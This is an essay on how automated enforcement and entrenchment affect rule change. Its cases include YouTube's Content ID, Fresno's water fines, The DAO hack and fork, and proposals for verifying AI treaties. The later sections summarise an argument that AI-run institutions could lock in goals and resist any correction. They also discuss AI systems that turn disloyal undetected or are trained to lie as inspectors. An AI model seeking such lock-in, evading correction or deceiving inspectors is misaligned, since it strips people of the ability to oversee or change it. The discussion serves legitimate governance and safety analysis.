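Facial recognition lets the Chinese police enforce some rules with fewer officers. But no country fully enforces its rules, and this enforcement slack lets people try forbidden things. If one turns out to be harmless or useful, others can see that, and the people who do it have a reason to campaign to legalise it. Software that enforces a rule every time could prevent this, and a bad rule might then last partly because nobody can show what would happen without it.

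Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), explain how institutions can change without a crisis. Rules never cover every case, so people argue about what they mean, and those who dislike a rule look for leeway in how others interpret or enforce it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of change, and American copyright law can illustrate them.

| Type of change | What happens | Example |
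|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | In 1976 Congress replaced a 28-year term, renewable once, with protection until 50 years after the author's death |
| Layering | New rules join old ones | In 1998 Congress added a procedure for getting websites to remove infringing copies |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | Rules that mainly concerned publishers came to cover anyone who uploads a home video with music playing |
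| Conversion | People put existing rules to a new use | The Supreme Court applied fair use, long associated with quotation and criticism, to recording television at home |

Mahoney and Thelen expect drift and conversion where the people who apply a rule have a lot of discretion, and displacement and layering where they have little. Automation reduces that discretion, so gradual change should still be possible through displacement and layering, but both require someone to pass a new rule. If opponents can block the repeal of the old rule, only layering remains.

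### What copyright owners used to ignore

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and two film studios sued it a year later. Viewers kept recording while the case went through the courts. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in 1984, millions of households owned video recorders, and surveys showed that people mainly used them to watch programmes later. The court decided five to four that this was fair use, which is copying the law allows without the copyright owner's permission. If recorders had been built to block copying of protected programmes from the start, the court would have had no surveys of this use to consult, and few viewers would have had a habit of recording to defend.

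Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, described a similar situation online in *Tolerated Use* (2008). A tolerated use infringes copyright, but the owner takes no action, even if they know about it. A lawsuit may cost more than it would recover, or the copying may help sell the original. For example, fans write stories about characters they don't own, and the stories keep other fans interested. Wu argued that much online copying was, in practice, becoming acceptable until the owner objected.

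However, people cannot rely on this tolerance. An owner who has ignored many fan videos can still demand the removal of one that makes fun of the company.

### How Content ID works

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over copyright. The same year YouTube, which belongs to Google, launched Content ID, a system that finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, describe how it handles music:

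1. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference recording and states which rights it holds in which countries. It also chooses what should happen to videos that match. It can block them, leave them up and collect their advertising revenue, or just track how many people watch.
2. YouTube turns the recording into a digital fingerprint and compares every upload with it. The software looks for the same recording first and then for the same melody, so it can also catch cover versions.
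3. When the software finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and applies the owner's choice. Nobody has to look at the video.
4. The uploader can dispute the claim. If the owner doesn't reply within 30 days, the claim lapses. If the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the owner then has seven days to give up or file a formal request to remove the video.
5. If the request succeeds, YouTube removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader who still objects can get the video restored unless the owner sues.

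The company that made a claim is therefore also the first to judge any dispute about it.

In over 90% of claims, copyright owners leave the video up and take the revenue. Content ID had brought owners over $9 billion by the end of 2022, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, and over $12 billion by the end of 2024. Owners made roughly 2 billion claims a year between those dates, so the average claim earned less than a dollar. Content ID makes it worthwhile to collect sums that are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

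Content ID has therefore turned much of what Wu called tolerated use into something closer to licensed use. People can still make these videos, and others can still see and imitate them, which leaves more room for experiment than blocking would. But owners used to tolerate copying partly because finding it was expensive. Now they can find most of it cheaply, and an owner that switched from collecting revenue to blocking could take down many videos at once.

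### Does a low dispute rate mean few mistakes?

The latest figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a summary of YouTube's own report.

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2.5 billion, up 14% in a year |
| Copyright owners who used the system | 4,454 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12.8 million (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67% |
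| Appeals that uploaders won after an owner rejected their dispute | 75% |
| Claims that reached the point where the owner had to sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Share of those that led to a lawsuit | Under 1% |

Software made 99.63% of these claims in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automated claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. This suggests that the software makes mistakes less often than people do, but it doesn't show how often.

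When YouTube published its first report of this kind in 2021, it cited the low dispute rate as evidence that errors were rare. The American digital-rights group EFF called the idea "laughable". Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims, but the dispute figures don't show what share of the mistakes this corrected. It would be all of them if 0.35% of claims were wrong, but only about 7% of them if 5% were wrong.

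Uploaders have good reasons not to dispute a false claim. Most have less than a dollar at stake, and many never earned advertising revenue. Google warns in *Learn about Content ID claims* that disputing a claim without a valid reason can lead to the video's removal and a strike. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that in November 2026 YouTube began letting uploaders replace a claimed song with AI-made music, except in most of Europe. Replacing the song clears the claim without a dispute, so this option may lower the dispute rate even though it doesn't make claims more accurate.

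Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. In a small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, uploaders won 29 disputes, 21 of them only because the copyright owner missed the deadline.

Some people can't get a mistake corrected even when they appeal. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) retells one such case. In October 2026, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos used its automated takedown tool against Samantha Shokin, who had recorded a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. The tool may not have used Content ID, but the case shows that publicity can succeed when appeals fail. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform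 governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes public complaints as one of the main ways video makers challenge YouTube.

### The right tune and the wrong claim

A better way to measure accuracy is to upload music whose legal status is clear. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded thousands of videos with blank screens and kept them private so that only YouTube's software would check them. One group of 4,000 videos contained commercial recordings under copyright. Another group of 790 contained classical compositions whose copyright had expired, in recordings that YouTube's rules don't allow anyone to claim through Content ID.

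Content ID claimed 55% of the commercial recordings and 45% of the free classical ones. The software identifies music well, naming the right song in 98% of its claims on the commercial recordings and the right piece in 93% of those on the classical ones. But it always mistook the free classical recording for someone else's performance of the same piece.

The share of all claims that are wrong could be far below 45%, because few people upload free classical recordings. If 9,900 out of 10,000 uploads with music used protected recordings and 100 used free ones, Content ID would make about 5,410 correct claims and 45 wrong ones at the audit's rates. Fewer than 1% of claims would be wrong, but nearly half of the people who chose free music would face a wrong claim.

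Many errors come from information that owners supply. YouTube doesn't ask them when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright has ended. In the classical group, one claimant made 81 of the 417 claims, some of which listed music by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. In a separate test, the researchers uploaded music still under copyright in Europe. Where the American copyright had expired, 49% of the matches still led to a claim in the United States.

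Automated enforcement is also uneven. Among recordings of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of those from the three major record companies and 58% of those from independent labels. YouTube gives direct access mainly to large copyright owners. Small owners usually have to pay an intermediary, and some may decide it isn't worth the cost.

The audit did not test fair use, which is much harder for software to judge because a parody and an illegal copy may contain the same ten seconds of a song. Courts normally settle such questions, but according to YouTube's figures, the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025 led to fewer than 107 lawsuits. Judges therefore get few chances to decide what counts as fair use in online video, as the Supreme Court did for home recording.

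### Who decides what counts as speeding?

Even a numerical rule leaves room for interpretation, as Lisa Shay and three colleagues showed in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the speed limit. Each worked alone and wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

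For the same journey, the programs' output ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how far above the limit a driver could go, and whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, five minutes of speeding could mean one ticket or 300. Results still differed, though less, among programmers who worked from a specification that the researchers had checked against the law.

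One of the researchers, Woodrow Hartzog, argued that legislators set speed limits assuming that the police would use some discretion (quoted in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops*, 2014). Automation keeps this discretion but gives it to fewer people. Instead of an officer letting off one driver, a programmer can allow every driver five miles an hour above the limit, and drivers may never learn of it.

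This changes who can use Mahoney and Thelen's last two types of change. Uploaders have less room to reinterpret copyright by ignoring it, but YouTube and the copyright owners have more. YouTube doesn't ask for expiry dates, so in practice it has let some copyrights continue after they have legally ended. Language models could take this further, because they can apply rules that used to need a person's judgement. They might recognise a parody that Content ID would claim, but whoever wrote their instructions would decide for everyone what counts as parody.

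### Water fines in Fresno

Governments can automate enforcement too. Fresno, California, has restricted summer lawn watering to three nights a week since the 1990s. Five part-time inspectors used to look for violations. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the city randomly assigned households to either inspectors or automatic enforcement by smart meters, which record when a house uses water. The automatic system compared meter readings with a limit and needed no AI.

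Automation raised the share of households the city punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by 3%. Complaints rose by 1,102%, and the city suspended fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering and raise the limits on water use, according to The Hill's *Smart meter monitoring can help conserve water*. The council also banned fines based on meter readings.

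Fresno's residents lived with strict rules for over twenty years because the city hardly enforced them. *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, an article about the experiment, calls this kind of arrangement "optimal hypocrisy". A strict law satisfies the people who campaigned for it, and weak enforcement keeps it from bothering everyone else. Weak enforcement can therefore protect a bad rule as well as undermine it, since few people bother to repeal a rule they can ignore. Full enforcement made Fresno's voters notice the rules, and the council relaxed them, but it also brought back weak enforcement.

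The backlash in Fresno was about the rule and the fines, whereas the problem in Michigan was a system that accused the wrong people. Between 2013 and 2015, the state let software decide, without human review, that people had committed unemployment-benefit fraud. State officials later checked 22,427 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. The state agreed to review old cases and repay people only after some of the accused sued. The accused were too few, and perhaps too easily suspected, to win through an election.

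### When does full enforcement prevent change?

Much depends on whether a practice is already common when full enforcement begins. Suppose 50,000 people take up a forbidden practice each year, and the authorities make a share e of everyone doing it stop. The number of people doing it levels off at

50,000 / e.

If the authorities stop 10% of the people engaged in a practice each year, half a million people end up engaged in it, compared with only about 56,000 if they stop 90%. A practice that needs 200,000 supporters before legislators take it seriously would reach that number only under weak enforcement.

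If the authorities instead raise enforcement from 10% to 90% once half a million people have the habit, they stop 450,000 people in the first year, up from 50,000 the year before. That is likely to cause an outcry, as it did in Fresno. Full enforcement is therefore most likely to lead to a rule's repeal when it arrives late and to preserve the rule when it is there from the start. New products are the main concern, because a manufacturer can build the restriction in before anyone has formed a habit.

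Room for change also depends on whether enforcement punishes violations or prevents them. Five sixths of the violations in Fresno continued despite the fines, so residents could still see what happened when people watered their lawns more often, whereas nobody sees a video that Content ID blocks.

People who object also need to be able to complain to someone with a reason to listen. Fresno's council has a reason because it answers to voters, most of whom use water. YouTube's uploaders can't vote on its rules, and each usually loses very little, while a few thousand copyright owners share over a billion dollars a year.

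Automated rules can be much easier to update than rules enforced by people. If YouTube recorded expiry dates, its software could drop every outdated claim on the day a copyright ended. The change would be technically simple, but YouTube and copyright owners have little to gain from it. Some other software can't be updated by anyone, because its designers wanted rules that resist amendment.

When automated enforcement removes the leeway people had to break rules, legislators can also create legal room to experiment. American law bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In 2010 it recommended one for people who unlock their phones to install software that the maker hasn't approved, and the government granted it. Applicants have to show that the ban is preventing legitimate uses, which was easier in this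 case because many iPhone owners had been unlocking their phones without permission since 2007.

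## The DAO and AI-run institutions: commitments designed to be irreversible

YouTube can change Content ID's rules at any time, but others have tried to write rules that nobody can change, because a promise is worth more if its maker can't take it back.

Suppose two countries share an income of 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 20 and give the winner all the income. They are evenly matched today, but from next year country A would win nine wars out of ten. A promises to keep splitting the income equally, which would give each country 500 over the decade. But once A is stronger, it can demand most of B's half, because B could expect at most 10 a year from fighting. Even if A gave up the whole 100 this year, B would expect only about 190 in total. B therefore attacks now, and each country can expect 480 instead of the 500 it would have received if A had been able to bind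 itself to the equal split.

In what political scientists call a commitment problem, one side may be sincere when it makes a promise, but the other can see what the first will gain later by breaking it. James Fearon made this one of his main explanations of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Governments that borrow money have the same problem, as do majorities that promise to respect a minority.

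Formal entrenchment deliberately makes a decision hard to reverse. It can start a feedback loop, because people who expect a rule to last sign contracts and build careers that depend on it, and then they have a reason to defend it. Entrenchment is not a feedback loop in itself, since a rule that takes a two-thirds majority to repeal takes the same majority every year.

### How long constitutions last

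National constitutions are the best-documented attempts at entrenchment, and most don't last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes ambitious leaders as a principal threat to them, with wars and other crises adding to the danger. Another version of the paper puts their average life since 1789 at 17 years.

Of about 900 national constitutions, 14 have reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). If every constitution had the same risk of ending each year, an average life of 17 years would imply an annual risk of about 6%, and only about two of the 900 would have reached 100. Constitutions that survive their early years therefore seem much safer than new ones. Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that there is "a lot of infant mortality". Constitutions may grow stronger with age as people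 come to rely on them, or the fragile ones may have ended early. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, when the text is specific and when amendment is fairly easy. In Norway, for example, parliament proposes an amendment before an election and votes on it afterwards, so voters can replace the legislators before the final vote. Ginsburg and Melton credit this flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution since 1814. The American constitution is a counterexample because it is older and very hard to amend, though judges have changed its effect a great deal by reinterpreting it. Countries with calm politics may also find it easier to adopt flexible rules, so the rules may explain only part of why their constitutions last.

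Easy amendment keeps a constitution in force by letting its contents change, so it doesn't help make a particular promise permanent. Some constitutions therefore forbid amending certain clauses, but even those clauses depend on the judges who interpret them. Honduras made its ban on presidents serving twice unamendable in 1982, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the ban didn't apply, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

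### A fund that ran on code

Software seemed to offer a way to do without judges. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions kept in identical copies on thousands of computers. It also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold Ethereum's currency, ether, and pay it out when conditions written in their code are met, without approval from a bank or court.

The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that consisted of such programs. In spring 2016 investors exchanged ether for tokens that let them vote on which projects to support. The fund raised about $150 million, or 14% of all the ether in existence, according to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by people who opposed what happened next. Under the fund's terms, the code would prevail over any description of it. An investor who wanted to leave could split off a share into a new fund, but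 had to wait about a month before withdrawing the money.

In June an attacker found a mistake in the code for leaving. Fortune (2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money before it updates the balance. The attack worked in three steps:

1. The attacker's program asked The DAO to pay out its share.
2. The DAO sent the ether before reducing the recorded balance.
3. The payment triggered the attacker's program, which asked again while the balance still looked full.

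The attacker repeated this to move about $60 million of ether into a new fund. Ethereum's computers had run the code as written, so one could argue that under The DAO's terms nobody had stolen anything.

The month's wait gave everyone else time to respond. Friendly hackers used the same mistake to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Developers also planned to have Ethereum's computers refuse the attacker's transactions, but abandoned the idea when they found it would let others overload the network. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own software that would move the ether regardless of The DAO's code.

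In *To fork or not to fork* (2016), Jeffrey Wilcke of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supported Ethereum's development, wrote that no single organisation could decide whether to fork. He announced that a vote would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. Each ether counted as one vote, and over 85% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022).

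Opponents of the fork had good reason to complain about the vote. Ethereum Classic reports that it lasted less than 12 hours, that only 6% of all ether took part and that one address cast a quarter of the votes. That address didn't decide the result, because at least 80% of the other votes also favoured the fork. The low turnout is a stronger objection. The votes in favour came to about 5% of all ether, so investors in The DAO who wanted their money back could have cast nearly all of them.

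The fork also needed the support of miners, who add transactions to the record and earn ether for doing so. In one group of miners, 65% of the vote was against the fork, but the group joined anyway because the other large groups had chosen it and ether mined on the old version might be worthless. Adaptive expectations thus helped break a rule that the designers had meant to be unbreakable. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners had switched.

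### The people who kept the old ledger

Some users kept running the original version and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016), they wrote that "code is law" and that nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason. They argued that people around the world disagree about right and wrong, so a majority that can undo a theft can also undo a payment it dislikes. Their currency was worth $119 million by September 2016 (Fortune, 2016), and the original version was still running in November 2026.

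The DAO's rules executed automatically only as long as enough people ran the software that contained them. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small number of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. However, the minority who lost the vote could keep using the old rules, so they lost less than citizens who lose a constitutional vote and usually can't keep the old constitution.

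Such rules can still be hard to break. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a smart contract that many digital wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. In a vote the following spring, 55% opposed changing the software to release it. The frozen money was about half a percent of all ether, compared with 14% in The DAO, so a rescue would have benefited far fewer people. After the split of 2016, people also knew what damage another fork might do.

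### An institution run by AI

The DAO's investors recovered their money by persuading the people who ran the computers. If an institution were run by AI systems that would never agree to a change, there might be nobody to persuade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such institutions will be feasible once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think such an institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

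This is a far stronger claim than any earlier one about lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million, roughly 85,000 times lower than the 6% for constitutions. It would also have to make a return to earlier conditions practically impossible, which is Page's test for permanence. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is possible, but not that it is likely.

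The argument begins with preserving the institution's goal. Writing records only part of what its author thought, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that had discussed the goal at length with its founders. Digital error correction would protect the stored data by comparing copies and keeping the majority version. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them in many places. This part of the argument is convincing, but error correction would also preserve any mistake in the original goal.

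The institution would also have to apply the goal to situations its founders never imagined. For a hard case, it could start fresh copies of the stored mind and give them the evidence in different orders. If they disagreed, it could choose a safe but imperfect option or avoid the question. A very cautious institution could stop research in philosophy, or even in technology, to keep awkward questions from arising. But after a thousand years, a fresh copy would need a very long briefing before it could judge a case, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several copies discuss what to include, which would reduce this influence but not remove it.

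AI systems would then carry out the decisions. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can change sides, and replacing them with loyal AI would prevent most coups. This assumes that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has, but argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI would not have to be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could take its time over safety checks because it could ban faster rivals. They add that the AI's goals need only be close to the founders'. That may satisfy the founders, but if nobody can correct the institution later, a small error in its goals could do harm for a very long time.

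Even a loyal system might change as it learned, so the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and test them in simulated crises. It could also examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If a few systems changed at random, the rest would outvote them. But copies of the same AI share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misled one might mislead them all. Testers also can't simulate every situation, so they might miss a disloyal system that misbehaves only after years of a particular experience. To catch such a system, the institution would need to read its intentions directly, which Finnveden and colleagues think is more likely than not to become possible.

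Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity's future. At that rate, civilisation would last a million years on average, and AI systems with backup copies and nuclear power should last longer.

The institution could guard against human enemies by assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. The price trends cited in the paper imply that this would take 8 to 26 years, and the paper suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough. It expresses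 the least confidence about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a world with one central power.

This protection assumes that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power. That is a large assumption, because countries that expected to become permanently powerless would have every reason to resist while they still could, as B did. According to the paper, most major powers might instead agree to create the institution together. They could give AI systems goals that reflected everyone's interests, along with enough military power to enforce the compromise. This would solve the commitment problem, but each country would have to trust the AI before giving up the means to resist it.

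An institution's rulers could first secure themselves for a few decades, then use that time to make their position safer, so the institution would not have to be stable for a million years from the start. Much of the early spending would go toward set-up costs, so adding further stability might become cheaper. Entrenchment would then reinforce itself, because each gain in security would give the same rulers more time to increase it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that many people might refuse to build something they could never change. But rulers who only want to be safe for the rest of their lives might take the first steps anyway.

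### Checking a promise about AI

Checking whether others keep their promises requires much less than an all-powerful institution. Checking alone wouldn't have saved B, because B would have seen A break its word but been too weak to respond. Checking helps when it reveals a violation early enough for the other side to act.

Most proposals begin with chips because large training runs need many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre by visiting it and monitoring it continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines ways to track chips and enforce a compute threshold, a limit above which inspectors must check how a developer uses its computing power. It covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept inspections, and excludes ordinary processors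 and consumer graphics cards.

A developer could try to stay below such a limit by dividing the work. Training a model with 10^26 calculations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days at typical efficiency. If inspectors ignored sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, the developer could spread the chips across 58 sites of 500 each. This becomes more practical as researchers find better ways to train a model across distant sites.

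It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid large training runs but let people keep using existing models. It suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training usually requires much more data exchange than answering questions does. For example, at two bytes per parameter, the updates for a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes. Sending them over a one-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about 140 seconds, while sending a written answer takes a tiny fraction of a second.

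However, DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, can train models with about 500 times less communication. At that rate, the delay averages only 0.28 seconds per training step. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 also consists largely of answering questions, so some training looks like ordinary use. Where inspectors can't tell the two apart, the draft treaty would require owners to switch the chips off, which could be very expensive.

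Inspectors could also check random samples of a developer's work. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later confirm how the developer trained it. If a developer lied about 1% of its training, inspectors who rechecked 300 random pieces would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. This only works for chips the inspectors know about.

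Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint from an AI model's parameters, and changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. Two governments could use this to confirm that a file contains the model they approved, though not that the model is safe. Proving that a data centre is running that file is harder, and requires either tamper-resistant chips or repeating some of the model's computations on a trusted computer.

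### Inspectors that forget

Developers have good reason to keep human inspectors away from their models and code, since inspectors could memorise or steal what they see. An AI inspector might avoid this risk. The developer and the inspecting party would agree on a model and run it on a sealed computer inside the data centre. The model would read the secret material and report only whether the developer had complied, and both sides would then erase its memory. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using AI as this kind of trusted intermediary in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025).

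There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where researchers have built devices that measure a warhead but show inspectors only a green or red light. An AI inspector could answer more complicated questions, such as whether a training programme served a banned purpose, but it would be harder to trust. Either side might have trained the model to lie in certain cases, or the developer might word its documents to mislead the model. Repeated questions could also leak secrets, because 1,000 yes-or-no answers can reveal up to 1,000 bits of information. Both sides would also need to confirm that the sealed computer was running the model they had chosen, which is again the problem of identifying a model. For now, chip counts are a much firmer basis for an agreement than an AI inspector's findings.

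### Fair settlements and bad ones

Verification can support a harmful agreement as well as a good one. Agreements among companies to limit production and raise prices often fail because members secretly sell more. If each company could check the others' output, the cartel would last longer. Similarly, the inspections that let rival countries limit dangerous training could help a few governments or companies keep everyone else from building advanced AI. An agreement signed only by those in the lead might prevent a disaster and also make their lead permanent. The same tools work for both purposes, so the outcome depends largely on who helps write the agreement and how others can reopen it. Automated checks would also remove some of the leeway people have under loosely enforced rules.

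There are several ways to keep an agreement open to change.

| Device | If nobody acts | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The US ban on assault weapons began in 1994 and expired in 2004 | A minority blocks the renewal of a useful rule, or renewal becomes automatic |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays, but people have to consider it | New York asks voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention | The review becomes a formality |
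| Amendment rule | The rule stays | Norway's vote after an election | A minority blocks a needed change |

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living, so in 1789 he suggested that constitutions expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that people could not rely on their property and contracts if laws kept expiring. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that about half of all national constitutions last longer than 19 years.

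The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined several of these devices, and its history shows that a sunset clause keeps a question open only if people renew the clause along with the rule. The treaty took effect in 1970, with a review conference every five years and a requirement that members decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, so countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make another extension conditional on the nuclear powers disarming.

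A sunset clause can also bring back the commitment problem. If A and B signed a five-year agreement, A could use its greater strength to demand better terms in the sixth year. B would be safer with a permanent agreement that could be changed only with both countries' consent. But if that agreement were unfair to B from the start, A could block any correction. A sunset clause is most useful to whoever expects to be stronger when it expires. Scheduled review keeps existing protections in place but can't force anyone to improve them.

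Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI-run institution could resist all changes except those made through a process its founders approved in advance, such as a democratic vote. This is much better than fixing its goals forever, provided that voters remain free to organise and the AI obeys the result. Voters would also need a way to manage without the AI, so a sunset clause would have to fund a replacement or ensure that enough people stay practised in the AI's work to take over.
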